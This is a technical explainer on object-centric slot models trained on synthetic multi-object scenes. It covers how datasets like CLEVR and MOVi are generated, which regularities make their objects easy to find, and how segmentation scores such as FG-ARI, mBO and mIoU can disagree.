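# Object-Centric Representation Learning on Synthetic Multi-Object Scenes

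## Background: objects, slots and the question of natural abstractions

In object-centric learning, a neural network learns to describe an image as a set of vectors, one per object, without being told where the objects are. Researchers developed the methods largely on computer-rendered scenes such as those in CLEVR, a dataset of simple solids on a plain backdrop. A person looking at an image of a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cylinder on a grey background sees three objects, but the image file contains only a grid of coloured pixels, with nothing to mark where one object ends and the next begins.

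A conventional network would compress this image into one vector, a list of perhaps 192 numbers. The list contains information about all three solids, but no particular part of it belongs to the cube. An object-centric network instead produces three vectors, called *slots*, of, say, 64 numbers each. All slots share a format, so the same pattern of numbers stands for red in every slot, and any slot can hold any object. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) add the condition that neither the background nor the other objects should influence an object's vector.

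One weakness of the single vector is that it needs separate dimensions for each solid to keep three solids apart, even though the solids are interchangeable and have the same kinds of property. Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, compared a standard single-vector network with their own slot model, IODINE. The standard network kept properties such as position and shape in separate numbers when an image contained one object, but with several objects, changing one number altered several properties of several objects. In IODINE, changing one number altered one property of one solid.

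Representing a scene as a set of slots makes some operations almost trivial. With a single vector, they are harder because it is hard to tell which part encodes which object. The number of slots in use gives the number of objects. When Greff and colleagues gave IODINE seven slots and scenes of three to six objects, it typically left the spare slots empty. An object can be removed by switching off its slot before redrawing the image, or swapped with an object from another image by exchanging their slots. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025), a thesis, describes both edits on real photographs. *Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation* (2023) combines slots from several images into new scenes of nine objects, using a model that had seen at most six objects at a time in training.

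The slots form a set, so their order has no meaning. A cube, a sphere and a cylinder can be listed in six orders, all of which describe the image equally well, and ten solids can be listed in more than 3.6 million. A fixed convention, such as left to right, would pick one order but cause sudden jumps in the output when objects move. If the sphere rolls past the cube, the two must swap places in the list the instant one overtakes the other. A tiny change in the image then forces a large change in the output, which networks learn badly.

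A cleverer ordering convention does not solve the problem. *FSPool* (2019), a paper on networks that handle sets, uses the four corners of a square as its example. After the square rotates gradually through 90 degrees, it looks the same as it did at the start, so the network must list the corners in the same order as before. But each corner has moved to its neighbour's place, so a list that followed the corners smoothly would now have a different order. The list must therefore jump at some point during the rotation. *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (2019) attributes the problem to having a distinct "output 1" and "output 2", and recommends interchangeable outputs instead.

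*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a network whose slots have no fixed order. Slot Attention, the basis of most later models, fills its slots from random starting points, so any slot can end up representing any object. For comparison, the paper replaced Slot Attention with a plain network that wrote its slots in a fixed order. On CLEVR scenes of up to six solids, the fixed-order version scored 60.4 out of 100 for grouping pixels into objects, and Slot Attention scored 98.8. The fixed order probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the plain network also lacked the competition between slots that Slot Attention uses to divide up the image.

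### How a network learns slots without labels

Most of these models are autoencoders. An autoencoder, as Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, lays it out, has three parts. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a latent vector $z$, which is the compressed description, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an image $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction loss, which in its simplest form compares the two images point by point:

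$$L = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $i$ runs over the pixels. The latent vector has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the network cannot copy its input. It has to keep whatever helps most in reconstructing the image and discard the rest. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021), a set of lecture notes, therefore calls the latent vector a bottleneck on the flow of information.

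An object-centric autoencoder replaces the one latent vector with $K$ slots. The decoder works on each slot separately and produces two things from it, a colour image $\mu_k$ and a *mask* $m_k$. The mask gives, for every pixel, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly that pixel belongs to the slot. At each pixel the masks of all the slots add up to 1, and the finished image is the weighted sum

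$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{ik}\,\mu_{ik}$$

Suppose slot 2 holds the red cube. At a pixel $i$ in the middle of the cube, $m_{i2}$ should be close to 1 and every other mask close to 0, so the pixel's colour comes almost entirely from slot 2. Assigning each pixel to the slot with the largest mask value divides the image into regions, which researchers can compare with the true objects. Finding objects this way, without object labels in training, is called object discovery.

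The reconstruction error does not measure whether each slot represents a separate object. The error might be just as low if one slot reconstructed the entire image while the others stayed blank, or if the slots divided the image into vertical strips. So when a trained model puts the cube in one slot and the sphere in another, the explanation must also involve the regularities of the scenes, the limits that the designers placed on the network, or both.

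*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) traces the field from early autoencoders through Slot Attention to models for real photographs. Many of these recent models reconstruct the internal features of a large network already trained on other images, instead of reconstructing pixels. This network is usually a vision transformer, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for the patch's position. It then passes the vectors through layers of self-attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. The final vector for each patch therefore reflects both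 the patch and its surroundings.

Such a network can also learn without human labels. In self-supervised pretraining, researchers train it on a task constructed from the images themselves. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists several such tasks, such as filling in a missing region, restoring colour, and predicting where one patch lay relative to another. The DINO networks, which object-centric models often borrow, are trained on a different task, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a different crop of the same image (summarised in *PoseBench*, 2026). Researchers can then freeze the network and reuse its patch vectors for tasks it wasn't trained on.

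### The binding problem

Slots are one answer to the older question of how a system that registers features separately can keep track of which features belong to the same object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network that has one unit each for red, green, apple shape and pear shape. A red apple and a green pear activate all four units, and so do a green apple and a red pear. The network registers every feature correctly but cannot tell the two scenes apart, a failure known as the superposition catastrophe. The ambiguity is greater for the three solids, whose three colours and three shapes can be paired in six ways.

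Frank Rosenblatt pointed out a simple form of the binding problem in neural networks in 1961. Neuroscientists have argued about it for decades, because the brain also handles colour, shape and motion in different areas. People bind features so easily that the problem is hard to notice. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mug, whose rounded shape, smooth surface and muted colour come together as one object. The paper also cites Balint's syndrome, a neurological condition in which patients still perceive features but lose the ability to bind them.

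Slots avoid the superposition catastrophe by storing each object's features in a separate vector, with red and cube in one and blue and sphere in another. In their survey of the binding problem, Greff and colleagues describe networks that tie each slot to a place in the image, so that an object that moves may have to change slots, and networks that tie each slot to a category, which cannot represent two objects of the same category. Slots that any object can occupy avoid both problems, but if all the slots are identical, something has to stop them from all describing the cube.

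Separate storage also leaves open what should count as one object. Greff and colleagues treat this as a distinct and difficult problem, which they call segregation. In their view, the notion of an object depends on context and task, and is hard to define even for a tree, a hole or a river. This difficulty is not apparent with CLEVR's solids, but in a beach scene one would have to decide whether each grain of sand should have its own slot.

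### Natural abstractions and the two readings

The choice of units may be less arbitrary than the beach example suggests. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in the essay *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the information about most physical systems that matters far away can be captured in a summary much smaller than the system. For example, a gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. The hypothesis also holds that these summaries are the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of learners would arrive at roughly the same ones.

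Wentworth proposed testing the claim about different learners by training a system in a simulated environment with known abstractions and then looking for those abstractions inside the system. Rendered scenes seem well suited to this test. The program that draws a CLEVR image starts from a short list of solids with their shapes, colours, sizes and positions, and can record exactly which pixels each solid covers. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* formalises this set-up as an unknown generator that turns a set of true slots into an image and a learner that has to recover those slots, in any order. The first results looked excellent. On scenes of up to six solids, IODINE's masks scored 0.988 for agreement with the true masks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and a single-layer network could predict a solid's properties from its slot with high accuracy.

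The experiment tests only part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A CLEVR scene contains objects because programmers assembled it from them. If a learner recovers those objects, that is evidence about what learners converge on, but not that the physical world divides up in the same way. Still images are also poorly suited to finding information that matters far away, since the objects in them don't act on each other.

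Testing whether objects are natural units requires training without labels. Rubinstein and colleagues found that segmentation networks trained on annotated masks outline objects in synthetic scenes far better than slot models do. This is a good reason to use those networks for outlining objects, but it is poor evidence for natural units because the networks learned what to outline from the annotations.

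There are two possible explanations for the success of slot models. The first is that objects are natural units of the scene. Under this explanation, a solid's parts share a colour, a surface and a position, and vary from image to image independently of the other solids, so any learner that needs a compact description will end up with one entry per solid. The second is that the scenes and the architecture make objects easy to recover. Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) argue for this possibility in *ClevrTex*. CLEVR has three shapes, eight colours, two materials and a single backdrop, so a learner that merely groups pixels of similar colour will appear to have found the objects.

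IODINE provides evidence for both readings. When Greff and colleagues withheld green spheres from training, the model could still represent one afterwards, which suggests that it had learned more than a set of familiar blobs. It also still separated the solids when they removed colour from CLEVR. But when they trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it divided the images mostly into regions of similar colour. When they replaced its decoder with a more conventional one, its score on the six-solid scenes fell from 0.99 to 0.67. They had not tuned the replacement much, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop still counts against the first reading, because a unit that many different learners would find should not depend so heavily on the choice of decoder.

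Some of the better evidence for natural units comes from networks that have no slots. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on the patch vectors of a frozen DINOv2 network to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. It was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". On a network trained to fill in missing patches, the same method reached only 76.3%, so the training task matters a good deal. Singal (2026) reports in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the signal weakens as the patches get further apart and is worse on large objects. The networks therefore seem to encode which neighbouring patches go together more than they encode whole objects.

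The two readings predict different results when objects can't be distinguished by colour or material. Karazija and colleagues built test scenes in which the solids and the backdrop all have the same material, so only lighting, shadows and perspective reveal where anything is. A learner that treats solids as units could still use those cues, while one that groups pixels by colour would have almost no useful information.

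## How the synthetic scenes are made and what they make easy

The cues that reveal an object in a rendered image depend on how the program put the scene together. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR* for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about an image, such as whether it contains as many large things as metal spheres. The dataset has 100,000 images and almost a million questions. Johnson and colleagues wanted to test reasoning more than recognition, so they deliberately kept the images simple, with solids that are easy to pick out, and made the questions hard.

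### How a CLEVR scene is made

The generator is a script for Blender, an open-source 3D graphics program. According to its documentation, *CLEVR Image Generation*, the script starts from a stored scene with a ground plane, a camera and several lights, and shifts the camera and lights by small random amounts. It then adds between three and ten solids. For each solid, it randomly chooses one of 96 combinations of shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (small or large), material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and colour (eight options).

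The script adds the solids one at a time at random positions on the ground. It rejects a position if the new solid's centre would be too close to an earlier one's. It also rejects a position if two solids would have nearly the same left-right or front-back position, because questions about what is "left of" or "behind" something would have no clear answer. After too many failed attempts, the script deletes all the solids and starts again.

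The script next checks that no solid is completely hidden. It gives every solid its own flat colour, renders a test image without lighting or shading, and counts the pixels of each colour. Every solid must cover at least 100 of the image's 76,800 pixels, so a solid can still be mostly hidden behind another. Blender then renders the final image, with shadows and reflections, and the script saves the solids' positions and properties.

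The flat-coloured test image already shows which pixels belong to which solid, so it effectively contains a mask for each one. The original script wrote it only to a temporary file because question answering didn't require masks.

### From question answering to object discovery

Researchers who study object discovery need masks. For *Multi-Object Datasets*, Kabra, Burgess and colleagues (2019) adapted the public CLEVR script to save masks, rendered new images and dropped the questions. They released this dataset with several others and code for scoring predicted masks, so different groups could test their models on the same images in the same way.

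CLEVR6 is the subset of CLEVR scenes with at most six objects. Greff and colleagues used it for IODINE, and it became the usual training set, with the more crowded scenes kept for testing whether a model could handle more objects than it had seen. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) reports that the full dataset averages 6.2 visible objects per image, so the limit removes a large share of the scenes. Locatello and colleagues also cropped the images to centre the objects, and measured segmentation on 320 test images. The near-perfect scores on CLEVR6 therefore come from the less crowded scenes of an already simple dataset.

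The designers also supplied a good estimate of the number of objects. Locatello and colleagues gave Slot Attention one more slot than the largest number of objects in each dataset: seven for CLEVR6, six for Multi-dSprites, and four for Tetrominoes, where every image contains exactly three objects.

### Kubric and the MOVi videos

Kubric is a Python library that connects Blender to PyBullet, a physics simulator. *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) includes an example script that creates a floor, a light and a camera, then adds eight random objects. The script moves each object until it overlaps with nothing and gives it a random velocity. PyBullet computes how the objects fall and collide, and Blender renders the frames. Blender also exports masks, depth, the direction each surface faces, and optical flow, which is the movement of each pixel from one frame to the next.

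The five MOVi datasets, made with Kubric, become harder in stages. MOVi-A is close to a moving version of CLEVR, with the same shapes, materials and number of colours, a grey floor and a fixed camera. MOVi-B adds more shapes and colours, and varies the background colour and the camera's position. MOVi-C replaces the simple solids with 3D scans of real household objects and the plain background with photographs. Most objects in MOVi-D are static. *SAVi++* (2022), a paper on a slot model for video, reports one to three moving objects and 10 to 20 static ones per scene. MOVi-E adds a moving camera.

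Even the hardest MOVi scenes leave out much of the physical world, because Kubric could not simulate cloth, soft bodies, smoke or fire when Greff and colleagues released it. Every object therefore keeps its shape and has a definite surface.

The table lists these datasets alongside the others that researchers commonly use. Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes contain flat shapes. ObjectsRoom scenes show simple 3D shapes in a room with coloured walls, and ShapeStacks scenes show them stacked in towers. ClevrTex is a version of CLEVR with realistic textures.

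| Dataset | Images | Objects per scene | Shapes | Colours | Materials | Backgrounds | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-dSprites | 1 million in each of 3 versions | 2–3, 2–5 or 1–4, by version | 3 | White or random | None | Black, random grey or random colour | Masks, object properties |
| Tetrominoes | Over 60,000 | 3 | 17, counting orientations | 6 | None | Plain | Masks, object properties |
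| ObjectsRoom | 1 million for training | Up to 3 in training, up to 6 in tests | 4 | 10 | 1 | 100 | Masks, including sky, floor and walls |
| ShapeStacks | 310,000 | 2–6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 25 | Masks, stability of the tower |
| CLEVR | 100,000 | 3–10 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Object properties; masks in the later version |
| ClevrTex | 50,000, plus 10,000 with new shapes and materials | 3–10 | 4, plus 4 new | Set by the material | 60, plus 25 new | 60, plus 25 new | Masks, depth, surface directions, shadows, object properties |
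| MOVi-A | 24-frame videos | 3–10 | 3 | 8 | 2 | Grey floor | Masks, depth, optical flow, surface directions, trajectories |
| MOVi-B | 24-frame videos | Up to 10 | More than MOVi-A | More than MOVi-A | 2 | Plain, varied colour | As MOVi-A |
| MOVi-C | 9,750 training videos | 3–10 | 1,028 scanned objects | As scanned | As scanned | About 380 photographs | As MOVi-A |
| MOVi-D and MOVi-E | 9,750 training videos each | 11–23 | Scanned objects | As scanned | As scanned | Photographs | As MOVi-A |

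### Regularities that simple rules could exploit

Most of these generators build in regularities that would let a much simpler method than a slot network find many of the objects.

| Regularity | Where it holds | A rule that exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Each object has one colour | Every dataset above except ClevrTex and MOVi-C to MOVi-E | Cluster pixels by colour and position |
| Most shapes are convex, with no dents or holes | CLEVR, ShapeStacks, MOVi-A; ovals and squares in Multi-dSprites | Separate two pixels if the straight line between them leaves their colour |
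| Objects have similar sizes | Tetrominoes (always four squares), CLEVR (two sizes), ClevrTex (three sizes) | Split any patch much larger than a typical object |
| The background is plain and often the same in every image | CLEVR, Tetrominoes, MOVi-A | Treat the commonest colour as background |
| The program draws each object's properties independently | CLEVR, ClevrTex, Multi-dSprites | Cut the image where one side doesn't help to predict the other |

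Grouping pixels by colour alone would not be enough on CLEVR. With eight possible colours, about 92% of six-solid scenes contain at least two solids of the same colour, which would be merged. Grouping by position as well fixes most of these cases, because the script keeps the solids' centres apart, but it would still have trouble when one red cube partly hides another.

Slot Attention scored 98.5 out of 100 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, almost the same as its 98.8 in colour, so it doesn't need hue to separate the objects. But it could still group pixels by brightness and position, because each greyscale solid has a fairly uniform surface and stands on a plain backdrop.

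A harder test is the version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on a black background, where only outlines can separate one object from another. Locatello and colleagues report that Slot Attention scores 69.4 there, compared with 91.3 on coloured shapes. Crowding can't explain the drop, since the white version has at most three shapes per image and the coloured one has up to five. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, because two overlapping white shapes form a single white patch, and nothing in the image shows which shape the shared pixels belong to. The result suggests that Slot Attention uses shape to some extent, but relies heavily on differences in colour or brightness when they are available.

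Independent sampling makes one slot per solid a compact description of the scene, as the natural-units reading predicts. A pair of solids can take 96 × 96 = 9,216 combinations of shape, size, material and colour, but a network that describes each solid separately has to learn only the 96 kinds. The generator guarantees this advantage, but the case for separate slots is weaker in a kitchen, where a cup often stands on a saucer with the same pattern and each is partly predictable from the other. ShapeStacks is an exception among the synthetic datasets, because the position of each block in a tower depends on the blocks below it.

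In the MOVi-A to MOVi-C videos, every object moves and the camera stays still, so a model could separate objects from background by motion alone. Greff and colleagues tested SAVi, a slot model trained to predict optical flow, on the whole MOVi series. Its score for grouping pixels into objects was 82.0 on MOVi-A, 47.0 on MOVi-C, 19.4 on MOVi-D and 2.7 on MOVi-E. MOVi-C to MOVi-E use the same kinds of objects and backgrounds, so the last two drops come from the larger number of objects, the static objects and the moving camera.

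Several of these regularities can be measured. Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, define seven measures of how hard a scene is to segment. For each object, they measure how much the brightness changes inside its mask and how irregular its outline is. The second measure compares the area of the object's mask with the area of the smallest convex shape that encloses it:

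$$\text{concavity} = 1 - \frac{\text{area of the mask}}{\text{area of the enclosing convex shape}}$$

A fully visible sphere scores 0. An L-shaped tetromino covers four squares, and the smallest convex shape that encloses it has an area of five squares, so it scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

Two more measures compare the objects in an image with each other. One is how much their sizes vary, and the other is how similar their average colours are. Colour similarity is 1 minus the average distance between the objects' colours, measured as a fraction of the distance from black to white. Two objects of the same colour score 1, while a pure red object and a pure blue one score about 0.18. The remaining three measures are how much the background's brightness changes, how closely its colours match those of the objects, and how irregular its outline is.

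Yang and Yang chose the four object measures from more than ten candidates because these best distinguished synthetic images from real ones. The four are therefore a good guide to how the two kinds of image differ, but less reliable for identifying everything that makes an object easy to find. For example, none of the seven measures captures independent sampling.

### Who decides what an object is

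Yang and Yang consider it practically impossible to define an object from pixels alone. The programs that generate synthetic scenes avoid this problem by defining the objects in advance. Each CLEVR shape is a single mesh, the surface model that a graphics program draws, and each copy of a mesh counts as one object. A mug in MOVi-C likewise gets one mask covering its body and handle. A cube's shadow counts as part of the ground, and a red cube's reflection in a metal sphere counts as part of the sphere.

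The mesh alone doesn't determine what counts as an object. In Kubric's example script, the floor is a cube stretched wide and flattened. The photographic background in MOVi-C covers the inside of a large dome, which is also a mesh, but the script explicitly marks the dome as background. ObjectsRoom has separate masks for the sky, the floor and each half of the wall, whereas all of CLEVR's surroundings count as one background. A tetromino is four joined squares, and a mask for each square would describe the image as accurately as one mask for the whole shape.

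It is sometimes more useful to label a shadow as part of the object that casts it. *PruNeRF* (2024), a paper on building 3D models of scenes from photographs, uses a dataset rendered with Kubric, as MOVi is, but with masks that cover moving objects together with their shadows. The aim is to recover the static scene without the distracting objects, and removing only a moving bag, for example, would leave its shadow behind.

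On CLEVR, IODINE's slots contained each solid along with its shadow, although the true masks assign the shadow to the background. The usual score ignores background pixels, so this did not lower IODINE's score. A method that grouped pixels only by colour would probably have left the shadow with the floor, since it is dark grey on grey. But the shadow's position depends on the solid's, so describing them together is efficient. This is modest evidence that IODINE had learned what varies together in the scenes, though the shadow also touches the solid, and closeness alone might explain the grouping.

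## How object segmentation is scored

A segmentation score measures how well a model's masks match the true ones. Slots have no order, so the score can't compare labels directly. The most common scores instead use pairs of pixels, because whether two pixels belong together doesn't depend on how the slots are numbered.

### Counting pairs of pixels

An image of $n$ pixels contains $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Let $T$ be the number of pairs that lie in the same true object, $P$ the number that lie in the same predicted group, and $B$ the number that do both. The Rand index is the fraction of pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting the pixels together or by keeping them apart:

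$$\text{RI} = \frac{B + (N - T - P + B)}{N}$$

For example, 12 pixels that make up two objects of six form 66 pairs, of which $T = 15 + 15 = 30$ belong together. If a model keeps the first object whole but splits the second into two halves of three, it groups $P = 15 + 3 + 3 = 21$ pairs together. All 21 pairs are also together in the true segmentation, so $B = 21$ and the Rand index is 57/66, or 0.86.

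The trouble with the Rand index is that worthless predictions score well above zero. Putting each of the 12 pixels in a group of its own scores 0.55, and lumping all 12 together scores 0.45. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this by subtracting $E = TP/N$, the number of shared pairs to expect if someone shuffled the predicted labels at random among the pixels:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{B - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(T + P) - E}$$

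A perfect prediction scores 1, and a randomly shuffled one scores 0 on average. For the split object, $E$ is about 9.5 and the ARI is (21 − 9.5)/(25.5 − 9.5), or about 0.72. If the model merges both objects into one group, then $P = 66$, $B = 30$ and $E = 30$, so the ARI is 0.

### Telling splits from mergers

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) doesn't distinguish over-segmentation from under-segmentation. Suppose an image has two six-pixel objects and a model splits one of them into two three-pixel segments. The ARI is 0.72. If the true objects instead have six, three and three pixels, and a model merges the two small ones, the ARI is also 0.72, because swapping the true and predicted segmentations doesn't change the score.

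To separate the two errors, Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, proposed adjusted Rand precision (ARP) and adjusted Rand recall (ARR):

$$\text{ARP} = \frac{B - E}{P - E} \qquad \text{ARR} = \frac{B - E}{T - E}$$

Precision measures how many of the pairs that the model puts together really belong together. Recall measures how many of the pairs that belong together the model puts together. Splitting an object in half gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56, and merging the two small objects gives the reverse. The ARI is the harmonic mean of the two, which is why it comes out the same both times. (The code printed in the paper has precision and recall the wrong way round, so anyone who copies it should swap them.)

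Zimmermann and colleagues used these scores to measure the effect of using the wrong number of slots. They tested Slot Attention on CLEVR with 225 combinations of training and test slot numbers. Eleven slots are enough for CLEVR's ten solids and the background. Models trained with about 11 slots still segmented scenes well when given extra slots at test time. Models trained with far too many kept nearly perfect precision but lost recall, because they split solids into parts, such as the sides of a cube. With far too few, both scores fell, so the models were merging some solids and splitting others. Correcting the number of slots after training did not fix these errors. On MOVi-A, a video model with four slots did worse than models with more slots, even on scenes of three objects.

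Reconstruction quality correlated at 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with ARI, so someone who didn't know the number of objects could not find it by picking the model with the best reconstructions.

These results count against the natural-units reading, because the units the networks found depended on how many slots the designers gave them. But another experiment in the same paper favors that reading. When the models had to predict the scene from a new camera position, they were much less sensitive to the number of slots. Recall fell noticeably only at extremes such as 48 slots for scenes that needed five. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a model gains nothing by splitting an object in this task, because the camera never shows one part from a different viewpoint than the rest. If so, the reason for treating the object as one unit comes from the scene itself.

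### What FG-ARI leaves out

Most papers report FG-ARI, which is the ARI computed only on pixels that the true masks assign to objects. This is useful because, when the background is large, the full ARI can be high even if the model fails to separate the objects. For example, if the image with two six-pixel objects also had 88 background pixels, a model that got the background exactly right but merged the objects would have a full ARI of 0.98, because most pairs of pixels lie within the background. Its FG-ARI would be 0.

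FG-ARI uses the true masks to remove the background before scoring, so it doesn't measure whether a model can separate an object from the floor. A slot can cover a cube and half the floor without lowering the score. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) calls this leakage "bleeding" and shows examples that the full ARI detects but FG-ARI does not. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) gives a case in which FG-ARI is 0.958 but the full ARI is only 0.310, because the model has split the background into pieces.

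The two scores can also diverge when a model improves. Kara, Ammar and colleagues (2023), in *The Background Also Matters*, gave the background its own slot in a model for synthetic driving videos. FG-ARI rose from 50.9 to 53.9, while the full ARI rose from 6.3 to 28.6. They then discarded the motion cues from the top of the frame, where vehicles are unlikely to be, and the full ARI rose to 58.8 while FG-ARI fell to 52.3. But they don't trust the full ARI alone either, since it can be high even when a model has lost the objects in the background.

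Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues (2023) ran an even simpler test in *SPOT*, a paper on a slot model for photographs. They used Pascal, a collection of photographs that often show only one or a few objects, and assigned all the pixels in each image to a single mask. This scored 49.9 on FG-ARI, while the best real model in their comparison scored 24.8.

When a photograph contains one object, all its foreground pixels belong together, so a single mask matches them perfectly. The ARI is then 0/0, which scoring code conventionally counts as 1. Any split of that object, however small, scores 0. When there are two or more objects, the single mask scores 0. An average of 49.9 therefore suggests that about half the photographs have just one labelled object, and on those a model gets the highest FG-ARI by not segmenting at all.

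Researchers disagree about which error FG-ARI favours. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues say it promotes over-segmentation. *When Slots Compete* (2026) says it favours under-segmentation and leaves the metric out, even though the paper's own method of merging slots raised it from 32.24 to 64.11 on MOVi-E. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) allows for both. All three can be right, because the penalty for each error depends on the number and size of the objects. With two objects of six pixels each, splitting one in half gives an ARI of 0.72, and merging the two gives 0. With objects of eight, two and two pixels, splitting the large one in half gives 0.49, and merging the small ones gives 0.88. When one object is much larger than the others, it contains most of the same-object pixel pairs, so FG-ARI depends mainly on whether the model keeps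 that object whole.

### Scores based on overlap

The main alternatives compare whole masks. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels that a true mask $G$ and a predicted mask $M$ share by the number that either one covers:

$$\text{IoU}(G, M) = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|G \cup M|}$$

Because the union includes any background that the predicted mask covers, spilling onto the floor lowers the score. Mean best overlap (mBO) takes the best-fitting predicted mask for each of the $K$ true masks and averages the results, as *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) sets out:

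$$\text{mBO} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_j\, \text{IoU}(G_k, M_j)$$

Under this rule, one predicted mask can serve as the best match for several objects. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) forbids that. It pairs true and predicted masks one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total overlap, and an object left without a partner scores 0. The difference shows up when a model merges objects:

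| True objects (pixels) | Prediction | ARI | mBO | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | One object halved | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 and 6 | Both merged | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8, 2 and 2 | Large object halved | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 8, 2 and 2 | Small objects merged | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, the ARI is higher for the second prediction, while both overlap scores are higher for the first. Overlap scores give every object equal weight regardless of size, so a model that captures a table but misses the cups on it scores poorly. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues found that SPOT's mBO was best on objects that filled 20% to 80% of the image and declined as objects got smaller. They attributed this to the coarse grid of patches the model uses.

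Overlap scores are also sensitive to the exact outline, especially for small objects. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side of a 10-by-10 square, it covers 144 pixels instead of 100, and the IoU is 0.69. The same error around a 40-by-40 square gives an IoU of 0.91. Including an object's shadow in its mask also lowers the score. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024), which introduces a model that chooses its own number of slots, reports slightly lower IoU because the model's masks tend to include shadows, as IODINE's did on CLEVR.

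F1 at 50% overlap (F1@50) counts objects instead of averaging overlaps. A predicted mask is a hit if its IoU with a true object is at least 0.5, and a higher IoU doesn't raise the score. Precision is the share of predicted masks that are hits, recall is the share of true objects found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If a scene has two six-pixel objects and a model keeps one whole but splits the other into pieces of four and two pixels, the larger piece is still a hit and F1 is 0.8. If the model splits the second object into three two-pixel pieces instead, none of them is a hit and F1 drops to 0.33.

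Lahlali, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Distillation for 2D/3D Multi-Object Discovery from 2D motion*, report F1@50 because pixel-based scores favour models that get large objects right. On KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, their best model had a full ARI of 75.8 but found only 18% of the objects and had an F1 of 27.4. They point out that F1 also has a weakness, since a huge false segment counts as one mistake, the same as a tiny one.

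These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues also scored masks made of plain blocks, with as many blocks as the models had slots, and compared those scores with published results for Slot Attention. COCO is a collection of photographs that typically show several objects.

| Dataset | Blocks | FG-ARI, blocks | FG-ARI, Slot Attention | mBO, blocks | mBO, Slot Attention |
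|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 11 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 19.5 | 26.2 |
| MOVi-E | 24 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 20.4 | 24.0 |
| COCO | 7 | 22.7 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Pascal | 6 | 13.9 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 24.6 |

An FG-ARI in the forties on MOVi-C is weak evidence of partial success, because blocks that ignore the image score almost as well. The overlap scores separate Slot Attention from the blocks more clearly on the MOVi images. On the photographs, Slot Attention is not clearly ahead of the blocks on either score.

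### Slot Attention's two scores on CLEVR

The choice of score matters even on CLEVR, where the methods seem to work best. Slot Attention's published FG-ARI on CLEVR6 is 98.8. When Karazija and colleagues benchmarked it for ClevrTex, its mIoU on CLEVR was 36.6, with a standard deviation of 24.8 over three training runs.

Karazija and colleagues used the full CLEVR instead of CLEVR6 and trained their own models. They also computed FG-ARI for the same three runs and got 95.9, so the change of data and training runs lowered FG-ARI by only about 3 points between the two experiments. The other 59 points are the difference between two scores of the same masks.

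Most of the 59-point gap between FG-ARI and mIoU must come from background pixels. With an FG-ARI of 95.9, the model can rarely have confused one solid with another, though it could have missed a few small ones. Karazija and colleagues count the background as one more region in the mIoU, so a typical scene has about seven regions, and getting the background completely wrong would lower the mIoU by about 14 points. The object masks must account for much of the rest. Even if the background scored 0, an mIoU of 36.6 would mean the solids averaged only about 43, as expected if each mask were more than twice the size of its solid. Karazija and colleagues also attribute the gap to the tendency of such models to assign parts of the background to nearby objects.

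The large standard deviation suggests that this doesn't happen to the same extent in every run. Kim and colleagues found the same instability when they trained Slot Attention from different random starting points. The slots separated the objects from the background in one run but not in another.

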